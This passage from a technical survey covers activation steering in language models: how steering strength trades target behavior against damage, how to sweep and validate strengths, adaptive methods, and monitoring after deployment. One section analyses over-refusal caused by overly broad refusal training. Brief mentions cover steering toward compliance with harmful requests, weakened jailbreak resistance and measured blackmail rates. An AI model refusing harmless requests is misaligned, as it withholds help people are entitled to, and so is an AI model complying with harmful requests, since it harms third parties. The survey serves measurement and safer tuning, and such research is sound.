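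In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Raj compared the chosen direction in each of 109 steering settings with 20 random directions of the same length. The chosen directions shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 points on average, and the random ones by almost nothing. The comparison covers only the target behavior, not damage. Size matters for damage too, since loss on ordinary text rose with η across 56 of the settings (rank correlation 0.82).

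One random direction is not enough for such a test. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tried only one, which lowered the measured behavior by 6.6 and 7.8 points at two high strengths. The chosen directions still differed from the random one by 18 to 34 points.

If equally large pushes do unequal damage, distance alone can't explain the damage, but the idea of a normal range still could. In the formula by Xu and colleagues, damage grows slowly when a push runs along the region that activations usually occupy and quickly when it cuts across that region. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) instead divides a steering vector into a push along the concept and a sideways part. It predicts that a larger sideways part makes both the concept and incoherence appear sooner. But that also makes the whole vector longer, so testers can't separate the effect of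 direction from the effect of distance unless they hold the total length fixed.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the range explanation more directly. They trained a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic samples, on a billion activations from a Llama model. After steering, they mixed each activation with an equal share of noise and used the diffusion model to remove the noise. This should pull the activation back toward the normal range while keeping most of its content.

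The correction made text more fluent at the same degree of steering, for sentiment, persona traits and 500 randomly chosen autoencoder features. For an "evil" vector, text steered at a coefficient of 3 with the correction was as fluent as text steered at 2 without it. Both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency, so the correction doesn't make strong steering safe. The correction may also help by removing unwanted features that the steering vector introduced.

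### Separating direction from size

Adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the length of the activations. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied the two changes separately. Let x be an activation of length r, and s a concept direction of length 1. Then

x = r(cs + √(1 − c²) v)

where c measures how closely x points along the concept and v is the direction of everything else in x. They replace c with a chosen value γ and multiply the length by β:

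y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Suppose x is (0, 10) and s is (1, 0), so c is zero. Setting γ to 0.6 gives (6, 8) if the length stays the same and (7.2, 9.6) if β is 1.2. Ordinary steering with α = 7.5 gives (7.5, 10), which points in the same direction but has a length of 12.5.

The researchers first checked whether the direction or the length of a model's activations carries the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 92.5 percent accuracy using the full activations, 92.4 percent using only their direction, and 53.4 percent using only their length. The pattern was the same for truthfulness and toxicity, and in six other models.

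They then steered all seven models, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters, at several values of γ and β. The table gives each steered model's perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, along with the gain on the target tasks in percentage points. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, so lower is better.

| γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | Perplexity, β = 1.0 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Gain, β = 0.9 | Gain, β = 1.0 | Gain, β = 1.2 |
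|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 2.03 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.53 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.65 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 2.34 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

The gain falls between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7 at every length. Breakdown probably explains part of the fall, because perplexity at γ = 0.7 is 84 to 263 times its normal level. The fall is also smallest where the damage is smallest, at 2.5 points for β = 1.2 compared with 4.3 for β = 0.9.

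These results are further evidence that distance alone does not explain the rise in perplexity. If an activation starts with c = 0, moving it to γ = 0.7 shifts it by 0.76 times its original length when β = 1 and by 0.85 times when β = 1.2. Yet the longer move raised perplexity only about half as much.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. At γ = 0.7, the non-concept part shrinks to 71 percent of its original size if the activation's total length stays the same, but only to 86 percent if β is 1.2. Normalization complicates this explanation, because the next layer rescales its input, which would remove the difference between the two versions. The extra length does reduce the relative effect of what later layers add, which might limit the harm those layers do with a distorted input. The experiments don't distinguish between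 these possibilities.

In a smaller test, the researchers shifted steered activations sideways by a fixed angle without changing γ or the length. Perplexity rose by 15 to 21 percent in random directions and by 32 to 43 percent in the directions along which activations vary most. With only two cases of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it counts against the range explanation, because moving an activation along the directions of greatest variation should leave it fairly normal. Those directions probably carry information that the model needs for other things, which fits the next explanation better.

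### Features shared with other abilities

Pushing a model's activations toward one behavior also changes other behaviors that use overlapping directions. This could explain why clamping a refusal feature made Phi-3 Mini worse at exams without making it refuse the questions, and why steering against over-refusal weakened resistance to jailbreaks. The explanation doesn't apply to best-of-n sampling.

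Reversing the push helps separate damage caused by shared features from damage caused by distance. If a push toward a behavior damages an ability because the two share features, a small push the other way should improve that ability. Damage from distance alone should be equal in both directions. The average of the two losses estimates the damage common to both directions, and half their difference estimates the part that depends on direction. In the Gemma test, 93 percent of outputs broke with desperate steering at +2 and 27 percent with calm steering at −2, so the estimates are 60 percentage points for common damage and 33 for the part that depends on direction.

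A difference between directions doesn't prove that features are shared, because the edge of the normal range could also be closer on one side. Side effects from weak interventions are better evidence, such as the rise in age bias when Anthropic's researchers amplified a gender-bias feature.

Raj tested how well the overlap between two behaviors' vectors predicts side effects by steering toward one behavior and measuring the other. Every push was 20 percent of the typical activation length. Over 1,176 measurements, the vectors' cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the side effect. The correlation fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes. Overlap therefore gives a rough idea of whether the other behavior will increase or decrease, but hardly any idea of how much.

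When O'Brien and colleagues amplified the philosophy feature, the harm could have come from shared features or from pushing activations out of their normal range. Testers could find out which by removing a vector's overlap with a known ability, restoring the vector's original length, and measuring the damage again. If the damage to that ability disappears, the overlap caused it.

### A proxy that parts from the true goal

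Best-of-n is the clearest case of a proxy failing under optimization pressure, because selection is the only step that can lower true reward. Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way.

Steering doesn't optimize a score while it runs, so a faulty proxy can't directly cause its damage. A faulty proxy can still affect what developers choose to steer with, as when O'Brien and colleagues picked a feature for its effect on refusals of unsafe prompts.

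A developer can test for a faulty proxy by replacing it with a more accurate score and keeping the amount of selection or training the same. If the decline disappears, the proxy caused it. Some declines would probably remain even with a more accurate score. In the *ARMOR* experiments, for example, accuracy fell even though a program could check the answers.

### Rules that reach too far

Overly broad rules explain much of the over-refusal that follows heavy refusal training, the excessive tool use that follows broad instructions, and probably the historical errors of Google's image generator. They don't explain why a model gives wrong answers in mathematics when it isn't refusing.

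The best way to test whether refusal data simply damages a model in proportion to its amount is to add harmless counterexamples while keeping the refusal examples unchanged. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, this roughly halved refusals of harmless prompts. The counterexamples shouldn't have helped this much if the damage depended only on the amount of refusal data.

Too many refusals could also come from general caution rather than a badly learned rule. A more cautious model should refuse borderline requests first, whatever their wording. A model that has learned to react to a word will refuse "kill a Python process" and may answer a dangerous request phrased more politely. The models that Bianchi and colleagues trained to refuse harmful questions were less reliable at refusing harmful commands, which fits a learned reaction to wording.

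### Flaws of measurement

Sometimes the curve bends because of how testers score the answers. Testers recorded blackmail rates of zero when the text was unreadable, and counted repetition loops as obeying the system prompt. Faulty scoring may also explain part of the decline in Bas and Novak's trait scores. It can't explain Phi-3 Mini's drop in exam scores, because those questions have known answers.

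This is the easiest explanation to test, since it doesn't require rerunning the model. Testers can give the saved answers to another judge, or read a sample themselves, and see whether the curve keeps its shape.

Changing the test format can also change the result, though this requires new answers. Raj chose steering settings using questions with two prepared answers, then had the models write their own answers to 24 prompts per behavior. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behavior, without being told which answers came from steered models.

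| Behavior | Steered away | No steering | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy moved as intended. Hallucination rose by about 0.2 in both steering directions, which looks more like general damage than control of hallucination. A developer who saw only the two-option results could have concluded that the vector reduces hallucination, when it makes the model less accurate. The samples are small, and Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings.

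### Does the usable range shrink in larger models?

If larger models have a narrower usable range, results from small models will make steering look safer than it is. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small 2026 test of whether the range narrows with size in Google's Gemma 3 models. Its author subtracted the activations for "hawk" from those for "owl" in a sentence about the caracara, a kind of falcon. The author then steered models of different sizes toward "owl" and asked them what type of bird a caracara is.

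For each strength, the author plotted the share of answers containing the word "owl" and the loss of accuracy on five simple Python questions. The usable range ran from the strength at which the wrong answer appeared to the one at which coding failed. It was widest in the smaller models. The larger ones had no usable range because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

This is very little evidence. Only the caracara question covered every model size. Two more questions, about a capital city and a planet, showed the same trend in the three smallest models. With five coding questions, one mistake changes the score by 20 points. An answer such as "It is not an owl" would also count as successful steering.

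The task may also be unusual. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers. This would make it harder to induce a false answer but no harder to change the tone. In the comments, a researcher using a different steering method reports no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether larger models tolerate steering better. In Aparin and Gaintseva's tests, steering at γ = 0.7 without changing the length multiplied perplexity by 453 in their 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with an average of 152 across all seven models. At γ = 0.1, the large model was no worse than the average. But when Sprejer and colleagues used the Auto Steer tool on two Llama models, the 70B model lost 12 points of exam accuracy and the 8B model lost 18, with similar changes in behavior. A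 developer can't safely reuse a small model's steering strength on a large one, but there is no good evidence that either size generally tolerates a wider range of strengths.

### Computed, measured and unscaled turning points

Researchers can calculate where the curve turns in a few settings: single tokens in the simplified steering model, best-of-n, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the calculation requires the true rewards, which developers rarely know. They can therefore usually derive only the possible shapes of the curve and have to measure where it peaks.

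The curves for trait steering, clamped features and refusal examples are known only from measurements. No theorem limits them to one peak, and a peak can lie between two tested strengths.

Prompt wording has no units, but a reversal can still appear, because stretching or compressing the horizontal axis can't remove a peak. The order of the wordings does matter, however. Suppose a plain rule scores 60, the same rule in capitals scores 80, and the rule with a threat scores 70. This is a reversal if the threat is the strongest wording, but a steady rise if the capitals are. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which order is right.

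## Choosing a strength and checking it

Developers can rarely calculate where a response curve turns, so they have to choose a strength by testing. Bas and Novak point out that there is little systematic guidance on how to do this for steering. A sound procedure has five steps, whatever the intervention:

1. Choose a measure of the target behavior and a limit on side effects.
2. Test strengths from zero to well past the expected best.
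3. Find the strength at which the output breaks down.
4. Pick the best strength within the limit.
5. Measure that strength again on new data.

### The measure and the limit

Developers should choose the measure and the limit before they see any results. In the first section's trade-off table, the best strength fell from 4 to 2 as the weight on wrong refusals grew. Someone who knew the results could pick a weight to favor almost any setting.

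Researchers can limit steering strength by requiring the model to keep a minimum score. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, chose the strength that produced the most target behavior while keeping at least 80 percent of the model's original score on a test of general ability. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) discarded any strength at which the model completed fewer than 80 percent of its tasks. Losing a fifth of the model's original score may be acceptable in a research comparison, but few companies would accept it in a product.

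The side-effect tests should cover general abilities, closely related behavior and behavior under attack, the three kinds of specificity that Goyal and Daumé distinguish.

### The sweep

Testing an intervention only "off" and "on" gives two points, and a straight line, a plateau and a hump can all pass through them. A third strength reveals a hump only if it falls near the peak. A good sweep therefore includes several strengths and continues until the output clearly breaks down.

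Suppose developers steer a model to correct users' mistakes instead of agreeing with them, and count unreadable answers as failures.

| Coefficient | Mistakes corrected | Readable answers | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 100% | 70% |
| 1 | 58% | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 69% |
| 4 | 78% | 99% | 67% |
| 6 | 81% | 96% | 60% |
| 8 | 71% | 82% | 47% |
| 16 | 2% | 3% | 1% |

If the developers require at least 98 percent readable answers and 65 percent exam accuracy, they should choose a coefficient of 4. At a coefficient of 8, the share of all answers that correct the mistake falls from 81 to 71 percent. This is a false reversal, because the share among readable answers rises slightly, from 84 to 87 percent.

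Developers who stopped testing at 4 would have found the same setting but not learned how close it is to the limit. Exam accuracy falls by 7 points at the next step, so a small change in the model or its users could put a coefficient of 4 over the limit.

Developers can roughly double the strength at each step to cover a wide range with few tests, then try closer values around the best one. Zhu and Zhu tested only multipliers of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, so the best strength could be several times larger or smaller than the one they picked.

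In training, each strength needs its own run, and two runs at the same strength can produce different models. Sampling more answers from one model doesn't measure the variation between runs, so developers should repeat the runs that matter most. With a KL penalty, developers sweep from a large β to a small one. For best-of-n, HedgeTune can estimate the best n from a single set of labeled answers.

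### A two-step rule for steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a version of this procedure based on their theory. The first step is to find α\*, the largest steering strength before the model clearly degenerates. Signs of degeneration include nearly all the probability going to a few tokens and predictions that no longer depend on the prompt.

Developers can check for both without generating text by comparing the steered model's next-token probabilities for two unrelated prompts. If the probabilities are nearly identical, the strength is too high.

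The second step is to search between zero and α\* for the strength that produces the most of the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a chosen threshold. For weak steering, the rise grows with the square of α, so it can be roughly predicted from one measurement. If α = 1 raises cross-entropy by 0.01, a threshold of 0.04 allows an α of about 2.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the rule narrows the search but doesn't replace it. Cross-entropy on ordinary text misses some side effects, such as fluent false statements or weaker resistance to jailbreaks, so it shouldn't be the only limit.

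### How many answers to test

A sweep with too few answers per strength can hide a real bend or suggest a false one. Suppose the true success rate is p₁ at one strength and p₂ at another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, testers need about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers at each strength. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance.

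| Change in the true rate | Answers needed per strength |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,320 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. The last row matters for safety because harmful answers are often rare, and even a doubling of their rate is hard to detect.

Testing the same questions at both strengths can reduce the number of questions needed. If raising the strength turns 12 percent of questions from successes into failures and 2 percent from failures into successes, the success rate again falls by 10 points, but about 110 questions are enough to detect the drop, because differences in difficulty between questions no longer affect the comparison.

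Drawing many answers to a few questions has the opposite effect. If testers draw m answers to each question, and answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only

total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 29 questions, 10 answers to each and a correlation of 0.3, 290 answers are worth about 78.

### Measuring the best strength again

The best score in a sweep usually overstates the true success rate, just as the winner of best-of-n selection tends to have an inflated score. Suppose ten strengths all have a true success rate of 70 percent, and testers draw 100 answers at each. The standard error is 4.6 points, and the highest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the top strength will score about 77 percent. With 290 answers at each strength, it will score about 74 percent.

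The bias is smaller when one strength is clearly better than the others, but developers should still test that strength, and the model without the intervention, on questions they didn't use to choose the strength. New answers to the old questions aren't enough, because the chosen strength may suit those questions.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* used half of its questions for tuning and half for testing, because choosing a coefficient on the test data "would inflate the results". The researchers repeated the tuning with five random seeds and kept the coefficient that won most often. Between 85 and 88 percent of the final test questions were new. The selection rule did not account for damage to the model and could have chosen a coefficient that broke the output, so the researchers checked for that separately.

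Checking limits on side effects also requires enough data. Zhu and Zhu set aside 50 examples for tuning. If an unsteered model answers half of 50 exam questions correctly, their 80 percent rule requires a steered model to get at least 20 right. A setting with a true accuracy of 35 percent would still pass about 27 percent of the time.

### Units of strength

A steering coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports a typical activation length of about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, 40 in Qwen3.5 9B and 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B at the layers they steered. A vector of length 5 would be half as long as the activations in Llama, an eighth as long in Qwen, and about one eight-thousandth as long in Gemma.

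The usual solution is to state strength as a fraction of activation length, like Raj's η in the last section. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push separately at every token:

h ← h + α‖h‖v

where v has length 1. An α of 0.5 then always adds a vector half as long as the activation it changes. In an experiment that steered Llama 3.1 8B to keep mentioning the Eiffel Tower, the best strength was close to this value, but the range that worked was narrow.

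Half the activation length isn't a general rule. Sadeghi and Becker used a fraction of 0.1 as their reference in Llama and Qwen but had to use 0.01 in Gemma, where 0.1 had about 100 times the side effect. Scaling makes coefficients easier to compare, but models still differ in how much disturbance they tolerate.

The strength of steering also depends on how many tokens are steered, so a coefficient has to be read together with the positions it applies to. Zhu and Zhu show that a weak push at many positions can have nearly the same effect on a later token's attention output as a strong push at one. If ten positions receive equal attention, a push of 0.1 at all ten roughly matches a push of 1 at any one of them. This equivalence holds for a single attention calculation and doesn't guarantee the same behavior.

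Some methods rotate activations or blend them with a target instead of adding a vector. A 20-degree rotation has no equivalent coefficient, so comparing these methods fairly with vector addition requires a scale that applies to all of them.

### Comparing methods at equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker use the side effect as that scale. They wanted to know whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for steering. A direction could seem better just because its vector disturbs the model more, so they measured the disturbance on unrelated text:

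K = average of KL(unsteered predictions ‖ steered predictions)

The average is over next-token predictions after 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. For each direction, the researchers tested six strengths and recorded K and the effect on the target. They then estimated each direction's effect at the same K.

For a small push, K grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolated the effect linearly in √K. Suppose a direction has an effect of 0.2 at K = 0.0004 (√K = 0.02) and 0.4 at K = 0.0016 (√K = 0.04). At K = 0.0009, √K is 0.03, which is halfway between, so the estimated effect is 0.3.

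Steering along a direction close to the best truthfulness detector shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering along the difference of means did at the same K. A team that reused its lie detector for steering would probably have to do much more damage to the model to get the same shift.

For sentiment, the researchers chose an intermediate direction on one half of the data and tested it on the other half, where it beat the difference of means by 27 to 56 percent. The advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers built the directions from the same kind of text they steered. Testing on separate data guards against choosing a direction that did well only by chance, but it doesn't guard against a flaw that affects both halves.

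This scale also makes random-direction controls fairer. In cases where the models had been wrong and unsure, steering toward "unknown" raised the rate at which they said they didn't know the answer by 18 to 44 percentage points. Random directions with the same K raised it by only 1 to 9 points.

Equal K doesn't guarantee equal damage, because K covers only one token after neutral sentences and can miss repetition in long answers or a change in refusals. Sadeghi and Becker repeated their comparison at a quarter to four times the chosen K, and the best steering direction still differed from the best detector.

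Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, matched methods on the coherence of full answers instead. For each method, they searched for the coefficients that put coherence just above and just below a target, then interpolated between the trait scores at those two coefficients. This takes more computation than measuring K, but it captures damage in the answers users would read.

### Setting the strength for each input

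The best coefficient can depend on the prompt, as the theory by Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggests. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the model produced gibberish at a coefficient of 11 when the user asked "Who are you?", but when the user asked for business ideas, it mentioned the tower only when the coefficient was about that high.

Adaptive methods set the strength from the model's own activations. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes several. CAST turns steering on or off according to how closely an input's activations match a known pattern. Another method trains a small network to predict one strength for the whole input. MERA pushes each activation just far enough to reach a chosen classifier score, and leaves it unchanged if it is already there.

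*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces steering strength when an activation already points toward the desired behavior. It also weakens steering on prompts unlike its training examples and turns it off on the most unusual ones. This protects text quality but could be a weakness in a safety measure, because many jailbreaks are unusual prompts.

Heyman and Vandeputte compared a model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, which is a reason to vary strength within an answer. They then trained a method to imitate this pattern. The table gives trait scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, at two levels of coherence.

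| Method | At a coherence of 80 | At the coherence of prompting |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant strength | 89.0 | 50.1 |
| One layer, strength set per token | 98.8 | 74.7 |
| All layers, constant strength | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| All layers, strength set per token | 99.2 | 96.4 |
| Prompting | – | 95.7 |

Adapting the strength helped most when steering a single layer. When steering every layer, constant strength did nearly as well, and in Llama 3.2 3B it did slightly better (95.8 against 92.5 at the same coherence as prompting). Later layers apparently redistribute the effect of constant steering to the tokens that need it. However, constant steering at every layer was easier to overdo.

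### In-Distribution Steering

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, apply the strongest push that keeps an activation within the normal range for the target behavior. Their method works in these steps:

1. Collect prompts on which the model naturally shows the behavior and prompts on which it doesn't, and record the activations at the last token.
2. At each layer, use the difference of means as the steering vector v.
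3. Reduce the activations to the few directions that account for 40 percent of their variation.
4. Measure how far each positive example lies from the positive average, and set a boundary that contains 95 percent of them.
5. For each new token, use the largest α that keeps the steered activation inside the boundary.
6. Steer only at layers where the vector separates the two groups well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.7).

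The distance in step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the positive examples vary little. Finding α then only requires solving a quadratic equation.

Suppose the reduced activations have two coordinates, the positive examples center on (4, 0) with equal spread in both, the boundary is a circle of radius 2, and v is (4, 0).

| Activation before steering | α | Activation after steering |
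|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | (6, 0) |
| (3, 0) | 0.75 | (6, 0) |
| (7, 0) | −0.25 | (6, 0) |
| (0, 3) | 1 | (4, 3) |

An activation that starts closer to the target gets a smaller push, and one that has gone too far gets pulled back. In the last row, no α can bring the activation inside the circle, so the method uses the α that brings it closest.

Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In the open-ended tests, they steered toward hallucination, short-sighted choices and compliance with harmful requests. If steering raises the share of answers that show the behavior from A to B, the score is (B − A)/(1 − A). If steering lowers the share, the score is (B − A)/A. An increase from 40 to 70 percent therefore scores 0.5. These are averages over all models and behaviors:

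| Method | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

The adaptive method had the highest score by far, with slightly higher perplexity. But the researchers didn't tune the fixed coefficients, and in Gemma 2 2B the adaptive method's average strength was 1.5 to 4 times the fixed coefficient of 1. On harmful requests, where the two strengths were closest, the scores were almost equal (0.92 and 0.93). Some of the overall advantage may therefore come from extra strength rather than from adapting it. A comparison at equal perplexity would help separate the two effects.

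The method also needs labeled prompts and must calculate a strength at every steered layer and token. Its boundary covers only 40 percent of the variation, so an activation can look normal while being unusual in ways the boundary doesn't capture. In experiments, keeping much more of the variation made steering less effective, because distances become unreliable in many dimensions.

### What a fixed strength still does better

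On harmful requests, a fixed coefficient of 1 matched or slightly beat In-Distribution Steering, the adaptive method, in three of the six models, and it produced text with lower perplexity in all six. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, In-Distribution Steering cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B by about half, while both fixed coefficients improved it slightly.

Fixed strengths can fail badly too. In Llama 3.2 1B, raising the coefficient from 1 to 1.5 reduced the score on harmful requests from 0.73 to 0.05. The judge gave refusals and collapsed text the same grade, so it is unclear whether the model was refusing the requests or its text had collapsed.

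A simple schedule can provide some of the benefits of adaptation. Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. They compared this with steering throughout the answer, steering that gradually weakened, and two adaptive rules. DAS steers more strongly when steering would change the next-token predictions more, and ACT does so when a classifier finds less of the target concept.

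Several of the longer or adaptive schedules produced more of the target behavior, but none consistently beat the short push on both that behavior and general ability. A short push even affected the format of final answers that followed long reasoning. But the researchers limited most answers to 512 tokens, so its effect might fade in longer conversations.

A fixed strength is also easier to check because developers can sweep one number, plot the curve and reproduce the chosen setting exactly. With an adaptive method, developers still have to sweep its settings, such as the 95 percent boundary. An attacker who can influence the activations might be able to lower the strength that an adaptive method applies.

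### After deployment

A strength that passes every test can become wrong when the mix of requests changes. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 30 percent of medical requests and 2 percent of all others, and the developers' limit is 5 percent overall. If 5 percent of requests are medical, the model wrongly refuses 3.4 percent of all requests and passes. If a hospital adopts the product and the medical share rises to 30 percent, the rate rises to 10.4 percent, which is over the limit. Developers should therefore report side effects for each kind of request and recalculate the total as the mix changes.

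A new model needs a new sweep, even if it comes from the same company. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used coefficients ten times larger for Gemma than for Qwen, and forceful prompts written for older Claude models made newer ones overuse their tools. A change to the system prompt, a later round of fine-tuning or a new set of tools can also move the curve. Saved test questions make the sweep easy to repeat, but developers should add recent requests and new attacks to them.

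Monitoring can find problems that the tests missed, but finding rare failures takes large samples. Reviewers have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure that happens once in 1,000 answers. When the failure rate changes, developers can replay saved requests with the intervention off and at nearby strengths. If the rate has risen at every strength, the requests or the model have probably changed. If it has risen only at the deployed strength and above, the setting is now too strong.

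Reports that include the whole curve make these comparisons possible. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered three models with emotion vectors while the models answered a German voter-advice questionnaire. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and negative ones to the right, but the ranking of parties stayed the same under all 84 steered conditions. The other two models gave fixed answers to 89 and 95 percent of the questions, so steering could have little effect on their results. The researchers ask safety auditors to report the direction of an effect and the shape of its dose-response curve, not just its size at one strength.
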